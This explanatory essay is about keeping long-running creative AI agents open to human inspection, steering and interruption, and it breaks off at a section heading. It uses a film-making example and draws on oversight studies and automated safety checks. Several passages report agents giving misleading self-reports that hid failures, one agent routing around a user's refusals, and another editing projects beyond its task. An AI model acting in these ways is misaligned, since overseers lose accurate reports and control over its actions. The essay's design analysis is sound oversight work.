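# Keeping Long-Running Creative Agents Open to Human Inspection and Steering

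## What it means to inspect and steer a creative agent

A creative agent is an AI model that uses software tools to make something, such as a film, a website or a slide deck, over many steps. Given a user's brief, the agent plans the work, calls generators for images, video, text or code, checks the results and uses them to choose its next step. A plain image generator only turns one prompt into one picture. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of 230 such systems and 29 benchmarks. They count a process as agentic only if the system carries state from one decision to the next and at least one intermediate observation redirects later work.

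Some of these runs are now very long. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration where Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build an operating system prototype. Everyday runs are much shorter. Anthropic put the median uninterrupted stretch of work in its coding tool, Claude Code, at about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% of stretches had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures all come from software work.

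Suppose a user asks an agent for an animated short of 12 shots. Each shot costs $4 to generate, so the film costs $48 if every shot comes out right the first time. The agent writes a script, draws a reference image of the heroine in a red coat, and generates each of her shots from that image. When 8 shots are finished, at a cost of $32, the user looks at the work and decides that the coat should be green. The heroine is in 5 of the finished shots and 2 of the 4 still to come.

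### The parts of the system

The model acts through the *harness*, the software that runs its tools, holds its state and enforces its permissions. When the model requests a shot, the harness sends the request to the video generator and saves the result. A reliable stop button therefore belongs in the harness. The model may carry on after a user tells it to stop, but it cannot order another shot if the harness refuses the request.

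An *artifact* is any piece of work in the project, finished or not, such as the script, the reference image, shot 4, or the discarded first try at shot 4. Wang and colleagues use the word only for what the user finally receives. The wider sense suits oversight better because a user steering mid-run mostly deals with drafts and source material.

The *project state* is the stored record of all the artifacts at a given moment, with their versions, their relations and the user's choices. The relations that matter most for repair are *dependencies*, which are recorded links from an artifact to something the agent made it from. Five finished shots depend on the red-coat image. Once the user changes that image, those shots are *stale*, meaning that their files are intact but the image they were made from has changed. If the harness hasn't recorded the dependencies, somebody has to find the stale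 shots by watching the film and noting where the heroine appears.

The *action log* is the record of tool calls and results that the harness writes without the model's help. The *trace* is what the interface shows the user about the agent's steps, usually a selection or summary of the log. A *self-report* is the agent's own written account of what it did. For shot 5, the log might hold forty entries, including a timeout and two prompt changes, while the trace might be one line with a green tick. In the self-report, the agent might falsely claim that the coat matches the reference image. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that concealed failures. A user who has only the self-report cannot tell when it is misleading.

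### Seeing, changing and breaking in

*Inspectability* is how well a person can find out what the agent did, what it is doing and what its results are based on. *Steerability* is how well a person can change the course of the work and get the agent to carry out the change. *Interruptibility* means that a person can pause, redirect or stop a run at any time without losing or damaging work. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

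Suppose the film agent runs on a harness that shows every tool call live, opens any draft with a click, and links each shot to its reference image. The harness accepts no messages until the film is done, and closing it early corrupts the project. The user can easily inspect the agent's work but can't steer it, so they pay for each new shot with the red coat even though they can see the agent adding it.

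Suppose the harness shows only the finished film. The user can ask for a green coat, and the agent, which follows such requests well, makes a new film with a green coat in all seven shots. This system is steerable, but every pass has to run to its end, a pass that breaks off halfway leaves nothing behind, and the user cannot find out why the lighting in shot 3 changed along with the coat.

It is odd, but possible, for an agent to be interruptible without being steerable. A harness might save a *checkpoint*, a state the run can return to, after every action, and accept a new message at any moment without losing a frame, yet show the user only a progress bar. The user's message about the coat reaches the model but has no effect, because the original brief mentions the red coat a dozen times and the model keeps writing "red coat" into its prompts.

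Wang and colleagues use *traceability* for records that connect requirements, actions, artifact states and observations. Traceability covers most of what inspectability requires. They use *revisability* for the capacity to revise the parts that a failure affects without discarding accepted work. Revisability is narrower than steerability, since a system might repair its own mistakes well and still handle a user's change of mind badly.

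### Five things a user may want in mid-run

A person who intervenes partway through a run may want any of five things, and a stop button serves only one of them well.

- Pause. The agent starts nothing new and keeps its place. The user has decided nothing yet, and may only want a look at shot 6 before paying for shot 9.
- Redirect. The run goes on under a changed instruction, as with the green coat.
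- Take over by hand. The user edits an artifact directly, for instance by repainting the collar on the reference image, and then hands the work back. From then on the agent has to build on the edited version and leave the edit alone.
- Undo. The user has seen the green coat, dislikes it and wants the earlier state back. This works only inside the project. If the agent has already emailed a preview to a client, the email stays in the client's inbox, and what remains is a *compensating action*, such as a second email with a correction.
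- Stop for good. The run ends and will not resume. The eight finished shots should still play, and no job left running in the background should go on spending money.

These are different operations on the machinery, which is easiest to see in the notation that Wang and colleagues use for the agent's working loop. Let T be the task specification, Rₜ the stored form of the work at step t, and fₜ the feedback available at that point. The agent selects an action by its policy π:

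aₜ = π(T, Rₜ, fₜ)

The action updates the work through an operation U:

Rₜ₊₁ = U(Rₜ, aₜ)

A verification step V then compares an observation oₜ₊₁ of the new state with the task and produces the next round of feedback:

fₜ₊₁ = V(T, Rₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁)

The loop repeats until V accepts the work or the run ends. A person can pause the loop at step t, redirect it by changing T, take over by supplying the action aₜ instead of the policy, or undo by replacing Rₜ with an earlier R. They can also stop the loop permanently, whether or not V has accepted anything.

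This notation shows two mistakes that are easy to make. If the user undoes the green coat and the harness restores only the old R, T still specifies green, and the agent will paint the coat green again at the next opportunity. If the user repaints a collar by hand, it no longer matches the specification, so V may flag it as a defect and the agent may "repair" it. In both cases, the harness has to update T to match the user's change or ask the user about it.

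The EU AI Act divides these controls differently. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the Act calls for overseers who can intervene in a system and who can reverse, override or disregard its outputs. Reversing an output means undoing it, and overriding one is close to taking over by hand. A user can disregard a shot without any special control by leaving it out of the film, but the agent may keep using that shot as material unless someone marks it as rejected. Pausing, redirecting and stopping all seem to fall under "intervene", which is too broad a category for a designer who has to decide what each button does.

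### What is different about creative work

Researchers have measured agent oversight mostly in code and web tasks, and creative work differs from these in ways that affect the design.

Wang and colleagues define a *creative artifact* as one whose content, form, behavior or arrangement can be realized in several ways that all meet the goal. An automatic check can catch a heroine with three arms, but it cannot establish that this user would have preferred green. They caution that a second model acting as critic may add hardly any new information about a shot if it has the same tastes and weaknesses as the model that made it.

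When the agent regenerates shot 5 with a green coat, it is likely to return a different acceptable shot, with a new camera angle or a new expression on the heroine's face, even though the user wanted the old shot with only the coat changed. So a harness that regenerates more than it needs to can lose things the user liked and never thought to mention, in addition to the $4 cost of redoing the work.

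Users also change or discover their criteria when they see drafts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, as a website that would be fun to use. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. Mollick then asked for something beautiful and got a children's game with bells to ring, which led to another round of feedback. The agent made each fix in minutes but noticed none of the problems unprompted. Mollick could not decide whether the cause was a difference in taste, a poor specification or a weakness of the model.

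This is one user's account, and Mollick's wishes may have been fixed all along but unstated. The difference hardly matters for the harness, because the instruction arrives after the draft either way. In the same post, however, Mollick describes asking for "the most impressive thing" to share with readers, giving no feedback, and receiving a video that Mollick rated at the level of a human expert working in code alone. Some creative runs evidently need no steering, though almost any excellent video would have met that brief. A user who already has a particular heroine in mind is harder to satisfy on the first attempt.

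Undo in creative work should not delete what it removes from view, because rejected material may be useful later. A software patch that fails its tests is usually of little further use, but in a film, a rejected red coat may come back for a flashback, or a discarded street scene may turn out to be the right background for the credits. *JarvisHub* (JarvisX Team, 2026), which presents an open harness that keeps a project as an editable canvas, lets a rejected candidate serve as input to a later step.

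### Two earlier debates

Supervising automatic systems was difficult long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical and power plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. She observed that engineers automated these systems because they considered human operators unreliable, then left the operators whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. Those tended to be the hard tasks, and operators now faced them out of practice and without context. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency has to act before understanding what the process is doing.

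The operator cannot simply watch the system either. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention effective for more than about half an hour when very little happened in what they were watching. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge drew two design rules that still apply. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

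Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and hold that overseeing them wears down the skills that oversight needs. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from coding agents and chatbots, and the analogy only partly holds for creative agents. Bainbridge's hardest cases were processes that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight, but a half-made film can wait overnight. Bainbridge also described the impossible task of checking decisions that the computer was brought in to make better than people can. That seems less of a worry when the decision is whether the user likes the coat. The loss of context does carry over, because a user who comes back after six hours to two hundred artifacts is in the position of the operator called in from the next room. If people stop editing film by hand, taking over will probably be the first of the five interventions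 to become useless to them.

Fourteen years later, a similar dispute arose over everyday computing. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should operate their software themselves or delegate to programs that act for them. Shneiderman had coined the term *direct manipulation* in 1982 for interfaces with rapid, incremental, reversible actions, selection by pointing and immediate feedback. His main concern was responsibility. He argued that users can answer for the outcome only if they can see what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. He also thought that talk of intelligent agents led designers to neglect the interface. He described AI planning systems whose first users wanted to change the parameters but found that the designers had given them no way to do so.

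Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle them all with sliders and buttons, and that anyone with enough to do eventually has to delegate. People already let mechanics fix their cars without following every step. One of the lab's agents sold second-hand CDs for a user, with instructions to open at $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. But Maes said that users must understand what the agent does, never feel out of control, and still be able to bypass it. Shneiderman granted that adaptive algorithms might do good work "below the table" as long as the interface stayed predictable. By the end their positions were close. Maes thought that much of the disagreement arose because Shneiderman had in mind trained professionals with well-ordered data, while she had in mind casual users of the Web.

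Creative agents strengthen both positions. Maes defended delegation for tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. A wrong shot costs $4 and a wrong reference image can spoil seven shots. The user may well be a professional who wants control over the details, so Shneiderman's demands for visibility and reversible steps apply with some force. But nobody can operate a thousand agents by pointing and clicking for eight days, so some delegation is necessary. Maes and Shneiderman converged on an arrangement in which agents do delegated work beneath a surface that the user can read and edit directly. This still leaves open which decisions belong on the surface.

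## Choosing where a person steps in

The user of the film agent can get involved at four points. Before the run, they can set limits, such as a budget of $60 or a ban on sending email. During the run, the harness can show an *approval prompt*, a request for the user's permission, before every action. The user can also watch the agent live, ready to interrupt, or leave it to run and review the finished film.

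The user sets a limit only once, but has to foresee the case it covers. Prompting the user before every tool call can stop a bad action before it happens, but a 12-shot film with ten calls per shot would mean 120 prompts. Live monitoring takes up the user's whole afternoon. Review at the end is quick, but if the coat is wrong in all seven of the heroine's shots, redoing them costs $28.

The evidence on these choices again comes mostly from coding and web agents. The closest example to creative work is one image-editing task that eight people tried.

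### What people do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight. In *a priori control*, the developer sets limits and standing instructions before the task. In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. In *real-time monitoring*, the developer watches the run, and in *post hoc review*, the developer checks the result. They do not list approval of single actions as a separate form.

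The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent live. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given better context, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That is tolerable for a small coding task, but restarting the film would mean paying again for shots that were already fine.

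The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. If so, this finding may not hold for runs that last for hours. The sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and running costs hardly affected their decisions.

A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found more active supervision in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and a survey. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52% said they check the result at the end. About half said they set constraints in advance, 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 31% review changes step by step. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so people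 evidently combine methods. The 69% figure need not contradict the earlier interviews, because a person can stop an agent that looks stuck without having watched it closely. The practitioners were also describing their own diligence, and they probably overstated it.

Neither study shows which method works best. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four strategies that differ in how users delegate work and how closely they stay involved, tested with 48 participants in a live web environment. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions equally strongly once they were visible on the screen. This may be because, as the interviews suggested, whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a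 risky moment called for their judgment. In creative work, a pause button is similarly of little use to someone who doesn't realize that the agent is making a choice they might want to make themselves, such as which coat the heroine wears.

### Limits set beforehand

A limit saves attention only if the user is willing to commit to it. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved every action by hand. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The last group first wrote a standing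 rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action by hand and 54% in the group with the model. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the by-hand group approved 40%. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group, a person had approved 133. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the matter, but the experiment cannot establish that. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

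The simulation put no real money at risk, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the by-hand group remained statistically reliable. "Overreach" here means any action the task did not require, whether or not the user would have minded it. Almost everyone, for instance, let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

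Even so, the result is a useful warning for the film agent. The harness can enforce a real limit like "Never email the client" without interrupting anyone. "Ask before spending money" produces a prompt for every shot, while a $60 budget also controls spending but lets the person approve it in advance.

Limiting where an agent may act also does not confine it to its task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. A film agent with permission to edit the project folder could recut the ending while fixing a collar and still be within its permissions.

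### Approval fatigue

When prompts come often enough, people stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One developer who did read every request called doing so exhausting.

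The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may well pay attention to plans and not to prompts, but these percentages can't prove it. Most commands are routine and safe, so approving them is usually correct, whereas a plan gives users a lot to disagree with.

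Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

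Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second model examines an action before it runs and blocks it if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding a tester after the automated check would have caught about 5% of what the check missed.

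These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted database. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Fatigue could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but testers with long sessions may have differed from the others in other ways.

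*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, answers some of this. On 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4%, but it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic concedes in the post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

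Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

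The evidence is fairly strong that having a person approve every action is a poor way to catch dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models oversight as allocating the attention of a reviewer who gets tired, and concludes that referring too many actions to a person can reduce safety.

Fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the user making the film has clicked "allow" on eight shots in a row, the agent has learned very little about which shots the user likes.

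Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee in the same study refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Suppose the user in the film example refuses to let the agent email a preview to the client, and the agent instead puts the file in a folder the client can open. The user needs a way to refuse the aim of sharing the preview with the client, as well as the single action of emailing it.

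### Watching the run and waiting for the end

Experienced users seem to move away from approval prompts on their own. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (uninterrupted stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

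Anthropic takes this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking every action beforehand and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop caring. But interruptions may have risen partly because people who no longer approve each action have more need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

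In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% changed the requirements mid-task. In creative work that share would probably be much higher, because users often find out what they want by looking at a draft.

Checking only at the end avoids interruptions but lets an early error spread. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which eight people tried five tasks, including the image-editing task mentioned above, on commercially available and open agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it.

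The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. More frequent checks mean more time confirming work that was fine but less time tracing errors and redoing steps. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The saving is modest, but the model counts only time, and redoing a shot can also cost money and lose details that the user liked.

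A later check can be at least as good as an earlier one if the person examines the right evidence, but people often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

### Repairing the overseer or relieving them

Mitchell and colleagues blame design for all this. In their account, an agent produces more material than anyone can follow, so people fall back on quick judgments and their skills decline. Their careless approvals may then count as successes when a company trains or evaluates the next agent, which would reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system.

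Their remedies fall into six groups.

- Friction at important moments. The user might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what an approval assumes.
- Better choice of decisions. The agent works freely within set bounds, related actions come up for review as a batch, and software checks whatever needs no judgment.
- Monitoring of the overseer. A deployer can track whether people spend less and less time on each review, or plant known errors (*canaries*) to see if they catch them.
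- Training, including regular practice without AI.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Roles in which the reviewer is competent, has a reason to do the job well and does not profit from saying yes.

Several of these measures suit a company better than one person making a short film, who has nobody to rotate with. But that person could easily record a view first. A user who wrote down how they pictured the heroine before seeing her might have asked for a green coat before paying $32 for eight shots. They might also have written "red" and changed their mind only on seeing it. The paper acknowledges that monitoring the overseer is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

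The opposing case also starts from the limits of human attention. A classifier does not tire by the fiftieth command, so it makes sense to let software handle routine safety decisions and save the person for the few that matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) partly supports this view. It places the most valuable human involvement at decision boundaries and anomalies, though it adds that current examples do not establish the right threshold.

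In practice, the two camps agree on a good deal. Neither wants a person to approve 120 routine tool calls. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks, batch review and bounded autonomy, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues about what happens to the person relieved by an automated check. Anthropic treats inattentive review as a fact of ordinary use and gives the reviewing to software. Mitchell and colleagues think design causes the inattention and could reduce it. In their view, taking away routine decisions without other support leaves people out of practice for the rare hard ones, which is the irony of automation that Bainbridge described long ago.

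The experiment with 1,053 testers cannot settle this, because it compared software with people working under the kind of prompting that both camps consider bad. Even early in a session, though, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, which is discouraging for defenders of human review. People in Yan's by-hand group did better, blocking 60% of overreach, but they saw 18 actions described in plain language, seven of them out of bounds, while the testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that human detection depends heavily on what people see and how often. A better test would show the same dangerous commands to people who receive five well-written prompts a day and people who receive a hundred, then repeat this after some months to see whether their skills had declined.

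Present evidence favors the automated check as the default for dangerous commands. It is still unclear whether people lose the ability to judge the remaining cases. Neither camp's evidence is very relevant to the most common decisions in a creative project, which are not dangerous but may still lead to a result the user hates.

### Sorting the decisions

Commercial agents already involve people in several ways. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. These schemes use mainly risk to decide when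 a person steps in. For a creative agent, taste and the effort of redoing work also matter, which leads to three questions about each kind of decision.

1. Can the harness undo it completely? If not, the user should either forbid the action beforehand or approve it each time, before it happens. Asking afterward is only a notification. Such actions should be rare enough to keep the prompts readable. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible, though a model made that estimate.
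2. Is it a matter of taste? If the brief, a fact or a test can settle the question, software can check it. If the answer depends on what this user likes, the user has to see it at some point.
3. What would it cost to redo? This determines when the user should see it.

The third question comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the user would want a change, R the cost of redoing everything made from the decision by the time they would otherwise notice, and c the cost of interrupting them. Stopping to ask is worthwhile when

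p × R > c

Suppose p is one in four for both the heroine's coat and the camera angle in shot 9. Seven shots depend on the coat, so R can reach $28 and the expected waste is $7. For the camera angle, R is $4 and the expected waste is $1. If an interruption takes $2 worth of the user's attention (c = $2), the agent should stop to ask about the coat and carry on with the angle. These numbers are guesses, and a designer will usually have to guess p as well. c also rises during a run, because each question makes the user read the next one less carefully.

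An automated safety check cannot take over the second question. As Anthropic describes it, the check in auto mode assesses what harm an action could do and whether the user authorized it. If a brief asks for a heroine in a coat, a red coat and a green coat are equally harmless and both authorized, so the check would allow either. It also reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results of those calls, so it has no access to the picture. And it skips edits to files inside the project because the user can review them through version control. That is sensible for security, but in a film nearly every creative decision is made through such an edit.

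A different model could look at the picture and predict the user's taste from earlier choices. A good prediction would lower p and let the agent ask less often, but it would still be a guess about a preference that may not exist yet. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) counts adapting to *criteria drift*, the change in people's standards as they work, among the benefits of human oversight. The user who wanted a red coat on Monday and a green one after seeing eight shots had not made an error on Monday that a check could have caught.

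The table applies the three questions to six decisions in the 12-shot film.

| Decision | Can the harness undo it? | Matter of taste? | Cost of redoing it | Where the person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a preview to the client | No | Partly | A correction can follow, but the email stays | Approval prompt every time, showing the file and the recipient |
| Delete rejected takes to save space | No | No | $4 a take, with no guarantee of the same picture | Limit set beforehand: archive them, never delete |
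| Wide or upright frame | Yes | No, if the client has specified a format | Up to $48 | Automated check against the brief; one question before shot 1 if the brief is silent |
| The heroine's coat | Yes | Yes | Up to $28 | The agent shows the reference image and waits before making her first shot |
| Camera angle in shot 9 | Yes | Yes | $4 | The agent carries on; the user can object while watching or at the end |
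| Redo a shot in which the heroine has three arms | Yes, apart from the money | No | $4 | Automated check, within a retry limit set beforehand |

A designer can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. If the harness archives rejected takes instead of deleting them, the agent no longer has to ask before removing them. Archiving wouldn't help with the email, but a ten-minute delay before sending would.

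R is $4 for a camera angle only if the choice affects a single shot. If the agent habitually uses low angles, a user who dislikes them may reject all 12 shots, which raises R to $48. So it is better to group decisions by the habit behind them, and to show the user the first low-angle shot before the agent makes the other 11.

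## Representing the project so that people and agents can both edit it

Where and how the harness stores the project state affects what the agent and the user can do. The agent can tell that the heroine's coat is worth asking the user about only if the harness has recorded that seven shots will depend on it. For the user to ask for "this coat in that shot", the coat and the shot must be stored as separate items that both the user and the agent can refer to.

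Projects are commonly represented in four ways: as a chat history, a folder of versioned files, a fixed pipeline of connected steps, or an editable graph, which the user usually sees as a canvas. No experiment seems to compare all four on the same task. The case for each rests on design arguments, working demonstrations and a few small studies, though the studies at least involve designers, writers and filmmakers instead of programmers.

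### Four places to keep a project

| Where the state lives | What the user sees | What the user can point to | What the user can change | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Messages in order, with drafts attached | A message, or anything they can describe | The next instruction | Layout, branches, which draft led to which |
| Folder of versioned files | Every saved file and its earlier versions | A file | Any file, with any program | What the agent made from each file, unless someone writes it down |
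| Fixed pipeline | The steps and their settings | A step | A setting or connection, followed by a rerun | Choices and hand edits made outside the steps |
| Editable graph or canvas | Drafts, rejects and the links between them | Any artifact or link | An artifact, a link or the brief | Whatever nobody records as a node or link |

Chat is the easiest of these to build, but it is hard to point at anything in it. tldraw, a company that makes whiteboard software, considers chat bad at handling words like "this" and "here", because the user types in a box separate from the work and the agent can't see what the words refer to. If the conversation includes two green coats, the user has to describe the right one, and the agent may still choose the other. *JarvisHub* argues more broadly that a linear conversation can hardly represent spatial layouts, version branches or the exact spot that needs an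 edit. Once a conversation outgrows what the model can read at one time, the harness also has to summarize or drop the early part, which may include an instruction such as "no hoods, please".

A folder is much easier to edit by hand. The user can open the reference image in any paint program, fix the collar and save it, and version control can bring back the earlier file. But the filename heroine_v3.png doesn't show that the agent made shot 5 from heroine_v2.png. Some systems keep extra records to supply this kind of information. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of agentic video systems, describes an editing agent called Crayotter that saves its plans, tool calls and intermediate renders along with the exports. Someone revising the film later can find out why the agent chose a stretch of footage and which operations depend on it. A folder with records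 this thorough is close to a graph stored as text.

The best-known pipeline tool is ComfyUI, where each box is an operation, such as loading an image or generating a clip, and lines carry results from one box to the next. This works well for jobs that people repeat, such as giving forty product photos the same background. It suits a changing project less well because the pipeline records how to make shot 5 but has no natural place to record that the user preferred the second of three takes, or repainted the collar by hand afterward. If the user reruns the pipeline, the repainted collar may disappear.

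In a canvas graph, boxes represent artifacts and lines show how they relate. Rejected drafts can stay next to accepted ones, and the user can click on a coat to show which one they mean. However, the harness has to maintain the graph by adding every line correctly, and a canvas with two hundred boxes may be no easier to read than a long chat.

Most systems mix these forms, so a designer has to decide which one is authoritative when they conflict. Wang and colleagues classify systems by the form to which the agent commits its revisions, a distinction that is also useful in design. If the graph is authoritative and the user repaints the collar in the folder, the agent will keep using the old collar unless the harness detects the new file and updates the graph.

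### How JarvisHub stores a project

JarvisHub, published in July 2026, works out the canvas approach in unusual detail. It has three layers. The *canvas state* stores the project, the *protocol bridge* checks what the agent reads from the canvas and writes to it, and the *agent runtime* chooses actions and calls tools. At turn t, the whole project is

Cₜ = (Gₜ, Xₜ, Mₜ, Uₜ, Lₜ), where Gₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ)

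- Gₜ is the graph, made up of the nodes Vₜ and the links Eₜ between them.
- Xₜ holds the contents, meaning the text and settings that people can edit and the media themselves.
- Mₜ holds provenance (how each artifact came about), details of execution and the current status of jobs.
- Uₜ holds what the user selected, edited or commented on.
- Lₜ holds the layout, meaning where things sit on the canvas and how they are grouped.

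Some of these letters have different meanings in Wang and colleagues' loop. Cₜ here serves the same purpose as their Rₜ, and Uₜ here is a record, while their U is an operation.

A link has three parts, (vᵢ, r, vⱼ): a starting node, a relation type and an end node. The relation types include reference use, version lineage, generation dependency, grouping and workflow continuation. For example, the red coat has links to shot 5, which uses it as a reference, and to the green coat, which replaces it. If these links had no types, the harness could not determine that a change to the red coat makes shot 5 stale but leaves the green coat unchanged.

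Each node has seven fields, vᵢ = (idᵢ, kᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ, mᵢ, sᵢ). Suppose the user has asked for a green coat, and the agent has drawn one version with a hood and one without. The node for the plain version might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| id | Stable identifier | n4 |
| k | Kind of node | Image |
| p | Position and local layout | To the right of the red coat |
| x | Inputs that people can edit | The prompt "heroine in a plain green coat" |
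| y | Output, or a pointer to the file | The picture |
| m | Provenance and error reports | Image generator, Tuesday, no errors |
| s | Runtime status | Completed |

Separating x from y lets a user edit the prompt without rerunning it. Until someone reruns it, the picture doesn't match the prompt, and the harness can show the mismatch.

The user rejects the hooded coat, approves the plain one and wants it in shot 10, one of the heroine's two remaining shots. This part of the project then has six nodes.

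| Node | Artifact | Runtime status | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | Script | Completed | Edited it |
| n2 | Reference image, red coat | Completed | Asked for red on Monday |
| n3 | Reference image, green coat with hood | Completed | Rejected it: "no hood" |
| n4 | Reference image, plain green coat | Completed | Approved it |
| n5 | Shot 5, with the red coat | Completed | Nothing yet |
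| n6 | Shot 10 | Planned | Nothing yet |

The links run from each source to whatever came from it:

- (n1, generation dependency, n5): the agent made shot 5 from the script.
- (n2, reference use, n5): it used the red coat as the reference image.
- (n2, version lineage, n3) and (n2, version lineage, n4): both green coats are later versions of the red one.
- (n4, reference use, n6): shot 10 will use the plain green coat.

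The two green coats have the same runtime status because both generations succeeded. Only the user's feedback in Uₜ tells them apart. A harness that recorded only successful jobs could easily use the hooded coat in shot 10. The hooded coat also stays on the canvas. Atelier, the creative canvas in *Protosampling* (2026), keeps its canvas tidier by removing deleted images from view while keeping them in its provenance record, and the user can restore them.

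### What the agent may change in one turn

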